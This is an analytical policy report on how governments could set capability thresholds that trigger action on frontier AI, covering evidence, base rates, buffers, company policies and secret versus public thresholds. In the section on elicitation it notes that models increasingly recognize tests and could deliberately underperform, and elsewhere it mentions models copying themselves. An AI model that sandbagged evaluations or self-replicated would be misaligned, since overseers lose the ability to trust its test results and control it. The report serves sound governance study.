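The Kigali example is better evidence for preparing drafts in advance than for setting triggers. No measurement set off the amendment, and the draft went unused until the politics changed. Chatham House accepts that the use of such drafts will still depend on political will at the time. A draft treaty shortens the negotiation but does not speed up the decision to act.

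Chatham House goes further on domestic powers, calling on governments to create emergency powers that are "automatically activated" under trigger conditions defined in advance. These would let officials quickly demand data from companies, temporarily restrict the operation of AI systems and open channels to other governments. Courts would supervise the powers, and strict transparency rules would apply. Chatham House leaves governments to define the conditions, which could be test results or events such as an attack.

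Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would commit countries in advance to ensuring that development of a model pauses if government safety institutes judge its risk unacceptable. The institutes would set a threshold for training compute and audit models above it during development, with deep access to the models' inner workings.

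This is stricter than the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission decide whether to demand a withdrawal after a bad test. It isn't quite a capability trigger, because computation determines only which models the institutes audit, and the pause depends on a judgement about risk with no fixed test score. The treaty would also depend heavily on institutes that do not all exist. Scholefield and colleagues say it needs both the US and China, but when they wrote, China had no official national institute, only five organizations with similar functions.

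Secrecy adds to the difficulty because an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in its own country, so other institutes would have to accept its results. Whether the United States or China paused would then depend on its own institute's findings. Each government would have to trust that the other's testers could report unfavorable results about a national champion.

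MacAskill's convention has a similar problem because it would admit only countries that verifiably paused. IFP thinks the US could enforce a domestic slowdown today by threatening legal action, but that a reliable international agreement would probably need better ways to check what other countries' data centers are doing. It recommends building prototypes, test sites and a fully verifiable data center. Engineers could hardly invent and install all this during a one-month pause, so a government that wants the convention to be possible has to fund the technology years ahead.

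### Thresholds in Chinese emergency planning

China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as a possible source of national emergencies. Official guidelines from September 2025 sort incidents involving generative AI into four levels of severity and divide the response into prevention, monitoring, rescue and recovery. The levels classify incidents, so a test result does not trigger a response under them.

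*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding capability thresholds to the first two phases. Developers of public generative AI services that could influence public opinion must already register their models and pass a security assessment. The proposal would also require them to write a safety policy and test their models for catastrophic risks. The policy would name several capability thresholds above the model's current level, and the safeguards the developer would add at each. A regulator could refuse to register a model if the model failed the tests or its developer had no such policy.

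China has some elements of a policy based on capability thresholds. A 2025 framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risk, with tests for cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. Under a draft national standard from February 2024, developers should pay attention to models that might copy themselves, write malware or help make biological or chemical weapons.

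Voluntary practice is more limited. Zhang and colleagues report that three Chinese companies promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, but none had done so. Western companies also broke this promise. In one survey, only three of 13 Chinese developers had published the results of risk tests. This record strengthens the case for making a safety policy a condition of registration, but a company that writes one only to get registered may choose thresholds it never expects to reach.

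Most of the proposal is an if-then commitment that the state would enforce. The refusal to register a model is the government's own action, similar to the licence in the MONITOR Act. Like any check before public release, it would come too late to address automated AI research. Zhang and colleagues also warn that thresholds work poorly against dangers nobody has thought to test for, and that the rescue and recovery phases need separate measures, such as suspending access to a dangerous model and having cloud providers cut off one that is copying itself.

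### Mobilization

In a mobilization, a government takes over AI development or directs a large part of the economy towards it. The strongest version is nationalization, while the mildest versions leave companies privately owned. For example, American presidents have used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make firms fill government orders first.

Wasil and colleagues imagine an AI system that could do five to ten years' worth of military research in one year. It could produce new weapons of mass destruction, and the theft of its weights could set off a destructive race with a foreign power. They think such a system would call for considerable oversight by national security agencies, "if not outright nationalization", under which only the defence and intelligence services could develop and use the technology. They also suggest that officials begin designing a secure national or international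 AI project that a government could consider in an emergency.

The scenario describes the condition in a sentence and gives no test for it. That is reasonable in a scenario, but someone drafting a policy would have to devise one. There is no agreed unit for measuring a year's military research. Some of that research consists of building and testing physical weapons, which a faster researcher cannot speed up much. An official who waited a full year to compare the results would act a year late. Even for AI research, where the data are better, METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up at Anthropic had a range from 1.3 to three. A similar margin around a measured fivefold speed-up would run from about three to more than seven, and a government could hardly justify seizing an industry on that evidence.

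Other proposals tie a central project to computation, which is far easier to measure than capability. In their review of draft agreements, Scholefield and colleagues describe two that would allow only a joint international laboratory to develop models above a compute threshold, set at 10^23 operations in one draft and 10^24 in the other. Both are far below the 10^25 at which the EU presumes systemic risk, so either rule would have moved a good deal of ordinary commercial development into the laboratory. Another draft describes a tolerable level of risk instead of setting a number. This standard could follow changes in capability better, but someone would have to interpret it.

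Nationalization is also harder to reverse than the cyber trigger's order, which lapses after 90 days, or a pause, which can end on a set date. A government that has merged several companies' staff, models and data centers can't easily separate them, and the people who run the new project will have reasons to keep it. This makes *C*, the harm from acting wrongly, very large in the earlier comparison of speed and false alarms. A test result might reasonably oblige a president to convene advisers and open a prepared plan for nationalization, but it is poor grounds for an automatic takeover.

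A mobilization that only strengthens defences is different, because a legislature could accept many false alarms and set the threshold low. Suppose an openly published model breaks into three of the ten systems in the cyber trigger's test. Barring its release would be pointless, because anyone can already download it. A trigger could instead release emergency funds, assign government engineers to critical software and give defenders priority access to computing power for 90 days. If the alarm proved false, the engineers would still have repaired real flaws.

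## Deciding whether a model has crossed the threshold

Before a trigger sets off any action, someone has to show that a model has the named ability. A law might require that the model "demonstrably" crosses the threshold, but several kinds of evidence could meet that requirement, and they may conflict.

### Kinds of evidence

The easiest evidence to gather is a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that testers can give to every model. One hacking benchmark requires a model to take over a simulated corporate network in 32 steps. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) collected the results for recent models. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, never completed the attack in ten attempts. Two months later, GPT-5.5 completed it twice and Mythos Preview six times.

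A controlled trial compares people who have the model with people who don't. Anthropic has run such trials for biological weapons, scoring the laboratory protocols that participants wrote. Claude Opus 4 raised the scores 1.82-fold and Opus 4.5 raised them 1.97-fold, just under the twofold threshold Anthropic had set beforehand. The trials were small and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so the 0.03 gap between Opus 4.5's result and the threshold may well be chance.

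Expert panels can judge evidence that doesn't reduce to a score. In the assessment of Mythos Preview, for example, reviewers found no attack plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed.

Evidence from observed use requires the least guesswork. TitanCA, a system that coordinates many AI agents, has found 203 confirmed and previously unknown flaws in open-source software, so nobody needs a simulation to show that AI can find such flaws. But a government that waits for observed use may first learn that a model has crossed the threshold when an attacker uses it.

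### From a score to a claim about the world

Before a test score can support government action, testers must infer from it what the model can do at its best, then what people could do with it outside the test, and finally how much harm would follow.

The first inference fails if testers don't get the best out of the model, which they call elicitation. Results depend heavily on how many tokens (chunks of text a model reads and writes) they let it use. On the simulated network, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off. A model that scores zero might therefore succeed for an attacker who can afford more tokens. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly recognize tests, so a model could also score low because it deliberately underperformed.

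A test can also overstate a model's ability if the tasks and their solutions were in the training data, because the model may have memorized them. The cyber trigger uses sealed systems for this reason, and the institute would have to replace any that leaked.

Even an accurate score goes out of date, because developers and customers keep connecting models to new tools. TitanCA's results came from many agents working together, and a test of one model working alone could have missed that ability. A drafter could require a new test every few months or whenever the developer makes a major change to the tools.

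Inferring real-world risk from test results is hardest for biological weapons. On a test of practical virology, the best models score about 52% and human experts about 22%, but an attack takes more than knowledge. Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into stages and multiply the chances of success at each. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 50% chance of planning the attack properly, a 2% chance of producing the weapon and a 5% chance of spreading it, which gives an overall chance of 0.05%. A model that made the planning perfect would only double the overall chance, to 0.1%, while one that raised the chances of production and spread to 20% and 50% would multiply it by 100, to 5%.

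A knowledge test can therefore show that a model lacks an ability but not that it has one, because an attacker whose model answers every question may still get stuck in the laboratory. That obstacle is only temporary, since AI tools for designing proteins and running laboratory robots are beginning to help with the later stages too.

For the last inference, from ability to harm, Anterola and colleagues use a simple product:

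expected yearly harm = number of attacks × chance of success × harm per successful attack

One paper estimates that giving the public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year in harm from cyberattacks. It uses mostly illustrative inputs of its own and assumes that defenders gain nothing from AI. It expresses confidence only that the added harm would exceed $1 billion. Restricting access could reduce the harm to about $1 billion, if attackers' effective access were 1.5% of what public release would give them.

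The cyber trigger does not require this last inference. The institute certifies what the model can do with its safeguards off, and the legislature has already decided that the ability justifies a 90-day bar. If the trigger's condition were "severe expected harm", testers would have to defend every number they multiplied to estimate that harm.

### How often an alarm is right

Even a good test can produce mostly false alarms if few of the models it examines are dangerous. Suppose testers examine 2,000 models, of which 5%, or 100, have the dangerous ability. The test flags 90% of the dangerous models (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of the harmless ones (its specificity). It therefore flags 90 dangerous models and 95 harmless ones, so a positive result is right only about 49% of the time. In general, with *b* for the share of models that are dangerous,

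chance that a positive result is right = *b* × sensitivity / [*b* × sensitivity + (1 − *b*) × (1 − specificity)]

A second test of the same quality can help, depending on how the rule combines the two results. The table assumes that the tests' errors are independent.

| The trigger fires when | Dangerous models flagged, of 100 | Harmless models flagged, of 1,900 | Share of alarms that are right |
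|---|---|---|---|
| One test is positive | 90 | 95 | 49% |
| Both tests are positive | 81 | About 5 | 94% |
| Either test is positive | 99 | About 185 | 35% |

In the earlier example, a 90-day bar on one model was worthwhile if more than 14% of alarms were genuine, and a single test meets that standard. The automatic national pause needed 76%, which only a requirement for two positive tests meets, but that requirement lets 19 dangerous models through, compared with 10 for a single test. A compulsory review costs little, so a government could require one when either test is positive, and would then miss only one dangerous model.

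The 94% figure depends heavily on the two tests' errors being independent. If both tests contain the same leaked problems, or both teams make the same mistakes in eliciting the model's abilities, the tests will tend to be wrong together. In the extreme case, the second test always gives the same result as the first, and the figure stays at 49%. It would be better to follow a benchmark with a different kind of test, such as a trial with people, but in biology that could take months.

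A negative result is far more reliable in this example. Of the 1,815 models that one test clears, only ten are dangerous, or about 0.6%. Once models have improved so much that half of those tested are dangerous, a positive result is right about 95% of the time, but nearly one in ten cleared models is dangerous. A government should therefore trust positive results more and negative results less as the most capable models approach the threshold.

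All these figures are invented, and real ones would be hard to get. To measure a test's sensitivity, testers would need models they already knew to be dangerous.

### How large a buffer should be

The cyber trigger is set at three break-ins out of ten, although the institute regards five as dangerous. Chance variation in the results is a good reason for that gap. Suppose the ten systems are equally hard and a model has a 50% chance of breaking into each, so it averages five break-ins. Its score would fall below a threshold of five 38% of the time, but below a threshold of three only about 5% of the time. The lower threshold also causes more false alarms. A model that averages only two break-ins would set off the trigger about 32% of the time.

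Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025) has the best worked-out buffer for automated AI research. The note treats AI as extremely dangerous once it makes a company's software progress three times as fast as in 2020 to 2023. Software progress means better algorithms, data and techniques, excluding extra computing power. A company that used to halve the computation needed for a given ability every year would then halve it every four months. The note estimates that this would probably require AI to automate more than three-quarters of research tasks.

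The company would pause if progress became twice as fast, unless it already had strong protections, such as security that could stop a foreign state from stealing its models. It would measure progress every two months. The pause would begin if three years' worth of progress at the old pace had taken 18 months or less and AI was plausibly the reason. The long window makes it less likely that one lucky discovery causes a pause.

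But a long window also uses up the buffer. Suppose the speed of progress starts at the old pace and doubles every 12 months. It passes three times the old pace after 19 months, but the 18-month average doesn't reach double the old pace until 20 months, when progress is already 3.2 times as fast, so the warning comes after the danger. Forethought allows a shorter window, one year's progress in six months, if AI is very likely to be the cause. In the same example, that rule would trigger the warning after 15 months, at 2.4 times the old pace.

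Neither rule would work if a new model suddenly made research much faster. For that case, Forethought suggests a test of perhaps ten research tasks. If the model couldn't do five of them unaided, the company could rule out a threefold speed-up. If it could, the company would pause and let a few employees try the model in a controlled trial. This is sensible because passing the test doesn't prove a threefold speed-up, and the trial would provide more evidence before anyone decides on a longer pause.

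### Companies draw different lines

AI companies don't agree on a threshold that a legislature could copy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared 12 company policies and found capability thresholds in only nine. Microsoft prefers to describe thresholds in words because descriptions are flexible, while xAI and the AI company Magic rely heavily on benchmark numbers. The table paraphrases the thresholds that Anterola and colleagues compared, taken from policies in force in spring 2026.

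| Ability | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | No threshold | Help with major attacks that adds severe expected harm | Automated attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automated discovery and use of valuable flaws |
| Known biological weapons | Significant help to people with basic technical training | Help to people with low to medium resources that adds severe expected harm | Meaningful help to novices, compared with the tools of 2021 |
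| AI research | Twice the usual rate of progress, plausibly because of AI | Progress well above historical rates | One generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months |

OpenAI's hacking threshold depends on what a model can do, but Google DeepMind's depends on the harm that would follow, so a model could cross the first without crossing the second. OpenAI measures a model's help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind measures it against a world without generative AI.

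These differences had practical effects in April 2026. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as "High" in hacking ability, added safeguards and started a trusted-access programme. Mythos Preview did better on the simulated network, but it crossed no threshold in Anthropic's policy, which had none for hacking. Anthropic restricted the model even though its policy did not require it to.

Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum threshold for hacking. A model would need stronger safeguards once testers could show that its rate of completing the whole simulated attack, within 100 million tokens, was above zero. Zero is a natural cutoff because no model before 2026 had completed the attack. The rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval to exceed zero, which is meant to keep one lucky success from triggering it, but with the statistical method they chose, a single success always does. The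 result therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of triggering the rule in ten attempts and a 92% chance in 50.

For AI research, they propose a threshold of five times the usual rate of progress for at least three months. They note that this produces as much extra progress as Anthropic's standard of twice the usual rate for a year, because (5 − 1) × 0.25 and (2 − 1) × 1 both equal one extra year. But a company can meet Anthropic's standard without meeting theirs. On Anthropic's internal index of ability, progress from Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to Mythos Preview in April 2026 was 2.66 times as fast as the earlier trend. At that pace, the company would make two years' normal progress in nine months, which is faster than its own standard requires but short of the fivefold rate.

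Existing law does little to settle such differences. The EU's Code of Practice requires measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, and SB 53 lets each large developer define its own thresholds.

### When a developer can't rule out a crossing

In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out, from their tests, that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 had reached its "High" level, but treated the model as if it had. Anthropic did much the same with Claude Opus 4. The company later said it was "less clear" that Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 fell short of its higher threshold, which concerns help for expert teams.

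By April 2026 Anthropic also doubted the wording. It wrote that its higher threshold, read literally, covered "many models already" because they gave experts significant help, but that this reading missed the risks the policy was meant to address. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for both novel weapons and automated AI research. A company may have good reasons to rewrite a badly worded threshold as its models approach it. If government action depended on the same threshold, the legislature would need to say who could change the wording and whether a change could apply to a model already under test.

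Under the default suggested earlier, the government would act unless tests rule the ability out, so it would also act when the results are inconclusive. In the base-rate example, this would resemble acting if either of two tests came back positive. This default suits safeguards and temporary limits on release, but a national pause would need much stronger evidence.

### Defining automated AI research

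"Recursive self-improvement" has no agreed test for success, unlike hacking, where a model either breaks into a system or doesn't. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" in the phrase is, and notes that people now use the phrase for AI's growing capacity to write code without supervision. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, from the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, Jackson asks how to distinguish it from routine AI development. If a model writes most of the code for its successor while people choose the experiments, reasonable drafters could disagree about whether the model is improving itself.

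Company thresholds mostly avoid the phrase by measuring how fast AI improves. But AI's contribution to research grows gradually, and its size depends on what one counts. Published measures for Anthropic alone differ widely. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* counts lines of code, Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) estimates the effect on researchers' work, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's detailed figures for the models' abilities.

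| Measure at Anthropic in 2026 | Figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code written by Claude | 80% | Salvaggio |
| Code merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | 8 times | Anthropic |
| Speed-up of their own work, by informal staff estimates | About 12 times | Cotra |
| Speed-up of research labour, from a simple model | About 10 times | Cotra |
| Rate of improvement in Anthropic's models, compared with the earlier rate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Bot Mutiny |
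| The same, with other developers' models included in the analysis | 1.4 times | Bot Mutiny |

Anthropic would thus be far past a threshold of "five times faster" on some of these measures and far short of it on others. Anthropic says the count of code almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Staff estimates are also doubtful. In May, METR (2026) criticized an Anthropic employee survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and thought the results provided little information about the overall risk.

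The larger figures can be consistent with the smaller ones. If computing power for training grows threefold in a normal year and better algorithms contribute another factor of three, the total gain is 3 × 3 = 9 times. Progress at twice that rate means a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times in a year. If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms must contribute a factor of 27, which is three normal years' worth. Cotra assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so the speed of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. Tripling that speed would take nine times the labour. She settles on about ten times, with wide uncertainty, partly because each further idea is harder to find.

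The word "double" in a statute could therefore mean very different things. On these assumptions, if better software doubled the rate at which a company's models improve, its software progress would have tripled. The company would already have passed the level for Forethought's warning and reached the one the note describes as extremely dangerous. However, the baseline years differ, and non-AI causes may explain part of Anthropic's acceleration.

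Drafters also need a fixed baseline. If they update the "usual" rate every year, a steady acceleration may never look unusual, however large it becomes. They must also decide how much the cause matters. Anthropic's threshold requires that AI plausibly explain the speed-up. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Anterola and colleagues point out that faster progress brings other dangers sooner whatever causes it, so a government could reasonably drop the requirement and avoid arguing over the cause.

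With the requirement in place, people who know the subject well read the same threshold differently. Anthropic said in its share offering filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thinks it has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had crossed the early warning threshold by 15 July, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Those two findings are compatible, since an early warning should come while the risk is still low. But an official who had to certify when the threshold was crossed would have had no obvious date to choose.

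Improvement has no natural step at which to draw a line, so any line will be somewhat arbitrary. The law could still name one index, one baseline period and one length of time, and have an institute recalculate the result every two months. Because the measurements are so uncertain, crossing the line would be a better trigger for an inspection than for a pause.

### Models kept inside the company

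Even a well-defined test is useless if the testers don't have access to the model. Outsiders usually first get access when a model is released, which is too late for a trigger based on automated AI research.

Release dates can also mislead. The fivefold rule divides the gain in ability by the time between two models, and outsiders may know only when each came out. If a company finishes two models three months apart but releases them six months apart, its progress will look half as fast as it was. The delay could be deliberate or simply come from safety testing. Anterola and colleagues suggest outside audits to address this.

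METR's investigation at Anthropic gives some idea of what an audit can achieve. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent 11 weeks there and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR lacked unrestricted access to the company's internal systems and unreleased models.

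Anthropic also kept most of the key evidence out of the public version. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. This is a serious concern, because publishing proof of fast AI research could spread the methods behind it. Salvaggio, who is sceptical of the findings, mentions that the company was about to go public. A company seeking investors may welcome the appearance of rapid progress, but it would have reason to play down that progress if crossing a threshold triggered government action.

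A law could partly address this by requiring developers to report when each model finishes training and when staff start using it, and by giving government testers access from that day. Officials could then examine the confidential evidence without publishing it. But the METR team, which saw that evidence, reported that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so inspectors with full access might still disagree about whether the company had crossed the threshold.

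## Exact, vague and secret thresholds

Legislators can write a capability threshold as an exact score, leave it as a general standard for experts to apply, or let officials choose a score and keep it secret. People call many thresholds "ambiguous", which can mean three different things. It can mean that nobody knows how capable a model must be before it can cause a disaster. It can mean that the law is loosely worded, for example if it bars models that pose "severe cyber risk" without saying how to measure it. Or it can mean that officials have an exact number and are hiding it.

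A threshold can be exact and public even when it is uncertain where the danger begins. The cyber trigger's threshold is three break-ins out of ten, for example, but nobody can be certain that models become dangerous at five.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

The best evidence on uncertain danger comes from climate economics. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) had 400 German students play a game in groups of ten for real money. Each player started with €31 and could spend up to €11 of it on chips for the group, ten at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each player, whoever had bought it. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, a "catastrophe" cost every player €15. A €1 chip paid the group only €0.50 in total, so it was worth buying only to prevent the catastrophe. Before buying chips, players proposed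 a group target and pledged a personal contribution, neither of which was binding.

Ten groups played each of four versions. In some, a spinning wheel chose the threshold, the loss or both after the players had decided.

| Threshold (chips) | Loss per player | Average chips bought | Groups that avoided catastrophe | Players who bought fewer chips than they had pledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 151 | 8 of 10 | 2% |
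| 150 | €10 to €20 | 156 | 10 of 10 | 2% |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 77 | None | 82% |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 80 | None | 75% |

Cooperation broke down when players were uncertain about the threshold, but uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce it. Players who didn't know the exact threshold proposed higher targets than the others but bought about half as many chips. If a group had bought all 200 chips, each player would have earned €30, compared with €16 if nobody had bought any.

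*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) then tested how much uncertainty a group can tolerate. It compared five versions of the game, with 500 students in all.

| Threshold (chips) | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10; the other six had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
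| 140 to 160 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | None | 18% |

Their theory had predicted a sudden change between the second and third rows. Suppose a group is buying just enough chips to be safe. A player who holds back one expensive chip saves €1 and loses €0.05 in shared payments, a net gain of €0.95. If the possible thresholds span *R* chips, the missing chip raises the risk of catastrophe by 1/*R*, which costs the player €15/*R* on average. Holding back therefore pays when

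15/*R* < 0.95, or *R* > 15.8

The missing chip costs the player €1.50 on average when the span is ten chips, but only €0.75 when it is 20. When the threshold is known, the fear of crossing it keeps everyone to the agreement. In that case, Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe". An uncertain threshold is still better than none, according to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, a later study that reviews these experiments.

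Much of this applies to AI. A developer or country that holds back bears the burden alone, while everyone shares the benefit, and most promises to hold back are not binding. Mengesha and colleagues argue that disagreement over where a threshold lies can block joint action on AI, as it has in climate negotiations. The uncertainty may well be worse for AI, because the students at least knew the odds. The results also suggest that governments that can't agree whether an AI-driven attack would cost $10 billion or $100 billion might still cooperate if they agreed on which models could carry one out.

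The game differs from AI development in other ways. The students had equal resources and made a single decision, whereas a few very unequal companies and states make decisions about AI repeatedly and can learn from each new model. No student gained anything by crossing the threshold first, but a developer might win a market and a state might gain a military advantage.

The most important difference is that the students had no government, whereas a legislature can attach a penalty to its own threshold. The cyber trigger bars release at three break-ins whether the real danger begins at four or at eight, so a developer willing to risk the danger still faces a definite ban. Barrett and Dannenberg similarly recommend that, where a climate tipping point is very uncertain, countries enforce cooperation by other means, such as trade restrictions like those in the treaty that protects the ozone layer.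 But a national law binds only the companies within its reach, so countries negotiating with each other would still face the students' problem.

### Stopping short and testing the line

Scholars of deterrence have long debated how exact a threat should be. If the line is exact, an opponent knows how far it can go without triggering the threat. Lebovic (2016), writing about efforts to limit Iran's nuclear programme, pairs the "red lines" that policymakers draw with the "green lights" they give to everything short of those lines.

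A vague line has a different weakness, which the economist Thomas Schelling described during the Cold War in *The Art of Commitment*. Some governments are vague on purpose, he explains, but more often they can't define a commitment in every detail. An opponent can then try a small violation, call it an accident if anyone objects, and go a little further if nobody does. Schelling compares this to a child who has been told not to go in the water. The child dips its feet in, then stands up in the water, then wades, and no single step seems worth a punishment.

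The same behaviour can support either view. RAND describes Russian, Chinese and Iranian tactics that push against the thresholds at which the United States would fight, without starting a war. The three countries may know where those thresholds are and stay below them. But *The West needs to draw the line on Russian, Chinese grey-zone provocations*, a 2025 commentary from the Australian think tank ASPI, attributes such behaviour to vague thresholds and calls for clearer ones.

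The better choice of threshold for a capability trigger depends partly on the penalty. Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer could build a model that breaks into up to five of the ten systems. The skills behind each break-in are worth $400 million in sales, and an order would cost the developer $1.5 billion. If the threshold is exactly three break-ins, the developer does best to stop at two and earn $800 million. Going on to five would bring in $2 billion but leave $500 million after the order.

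Suppose instead that the law is vague, and the developer thinks officials are equally likely to draw the line at one, two, three, four or five. Each extra break-in adds 20 percentage points to the chance of an order, which costs the developer $300 million on average. That is less than the $400 million gain, so the developer goes to five. If an order cost $3 billion, each extra break-in would cost $600 million on average, and the developer would avoid even one. With the exact threshold, it would stop at two in both cases. A vague line can therefore deter too little or too much, for the same reason that the students' cooperation depended on the range of possible thresholds.

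Schelling also notes that "uncertainty can work both ways", because opponents are more careful around a country known for sometimes overreacting. The June order against Anthropic followed no agreed threshold, as Transformer complained. It may have accidentally made other developers more careful, since OpenAI accepted a limited release of its next model two weeks later. But a regulator that regularly overreacted would probably lose in court, and it would frighten developers of harmless models too.

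An exact threshold suits AI testing for two reasons. First, a developer that stops at two break-ins has fulfilled the law's purpose, as long as the buffer is wide enough and the score is genuine, whereas an army that stops just short of a border is still a threat. Second, a fixed score prevents the child's tactic of advancing in small steps. If a panel had to decide whether each model was "significantly more dangerous" than the last, and each one broke into a single extra system, the panel might approve them all until one broke into all ten. Under the published threshold, the government would stop the model that broke into three.

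A government can also say exactly what it forbids but stay vague about how it would respond, as leaders often did during the Cuban Missile Crisis. A legislature could do this by publishing the score and letting the minister choose from several actions, but the minister would then need time to deliberate.

### Three versions of the cyber trigger

The table compares the cyber trigger's published score with two alternatives. In the first, an expert panel bars any model that gives "substantial help with serious cyberattacks". In the second, the institute keeps both the test and the threshold classified, much as the order of 2 June provides.

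| Question | Published score | Standard judged by a panel | Classified benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can plan? | Developers, customers, agencies and other governments | Mainly developers, once the panel has decided several cases | Officials and the developers they choose to inform |
| Who can evade it? | A developer that can keep its score at two while its model's real ability is higher | A developer that advances in small steps or persuades the panel | A developer whose models the government tests often enough to reveal the threshold |
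| Who can check the government? | Anyone who sees the certified score | Anyone who reads the panel's reasons, if it publishes them | People with security clearance |
| How could a court verify the finding? | Compare the score with the statute and review how testers ran the test | Ask whether the panel's judgement was reasonable | Examine secret evidence, perhaps without the developer's lawyers |
| How could an ally verify it? | Run the same kind of test on its own sealed systems | Convene its own panel, which might disagree | Trust the American agency or get access to its secrets |

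Even when the threshold score is published, a developer can't be entirely sure how its model will score, because the number of successful break-ins can vary by one or two by chance. But the developer can run a similar test itself to see whether its model is close to the threshold.

A panel's main advantage is that it can respond to dangers the drafters missed, such as what many copies of a model can do together. The standard would also become more exact as the panel published decisions. But only a few frontier models come out each year, and the early decisions might concern models too weak to be a useful guide to later ones.

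The United States already has a classified threshold. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that officials share it with developers only "as appropriate". Developers may therefore not know in advance whether their models meet it, as the law firm Ropes & Gray warned in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026).

Keeping the test itself secret makes sense because a public benchmark could help adversaries work out which attacks the government can and can't detect. Hickok (2026) accepts this in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, but objects that the order requires no unclassified reports to Congress and gives Congress's audit office no role. She also expects few foreign governments to trust the NSA, an intelligence agency, to certify AI systems for their use.

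The White House also declined to publish the framework for the reviews, which The Next Web notes is not classified. In September, Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued federal agencies over the framework. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

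In *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), Kristian Stout of ICLE, a law and economics research center, praises the order for keeping reviews voluntary. But he warns that a review based on classified benchmarks could "grow teeth later", for instance if officials used it to press developers over lawful content.

There is little reason to keep the number secret. A secret threshold leaves developers as uncertain as a vague one does, with the same risk of deterring too little or too much. Hickok presumes that participating companies learn their own models' scores, so they could also narrow down the threshold from officials' decisions. If officials clear a developer's model that scored two and hold back one that scored four, the developer knows the threshold is three or four, while the public and smaller companies still know nothing about it.

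Officials could also change a secret threshold after seeing a model's score, and nobody outside the government could tell. A government that kept its threshold secret could reduce this risk by depositing a dated copy with a court or an inspector general before each test.

### A public line with confidential test items

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework*, De Mooy (2026) proposes a compromise in which the government would publish the threshold that triggers a review but keep its detailed tests classified. She points out that export-control rules have worked this way for decades. The government publishes limits, such as the length of an encryption key, so that companies can determine their obligations, while keeping its assessment methods secret.

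De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, would accept a public threshold based on either computation or capability. She also wants developers to be able to predict, before training ends, whether the government will review a model. Only a compute threshold makes this fully possible, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. But De Mooy calls computation "a screen, not a definition of risk". A legislature could therefore pair a compute threshold for testing with a published score that determines which models the government holds back. If it published only the threshold for review, customers would still not know when they might lose access to a model.

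The comparison with encryption is imperfect because anyone can measure the length of a key, whereas a score of three break-ins depends on which ten systems the testers choose. A model that averages two break-ins has about a 32% chance of reaching the threshold of three. If the institute switched to easier systems, on which the same model averaged four, that chance would rise to about 83%. Officials could therefore make the rule much stricter or looser without changing the published number.

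Several safeguards would make this harder. The law could specify the kinds of software the test must include and require the institute to choose the ten systems before it sees the model. The institute could also run a few older public models on each new set and publish their scores. If their average rose from two break-ins to four, outsiders would know the test had become easier. Once software makers had fixed the flaws in an old set, the institute could publish it for researchers to examine.

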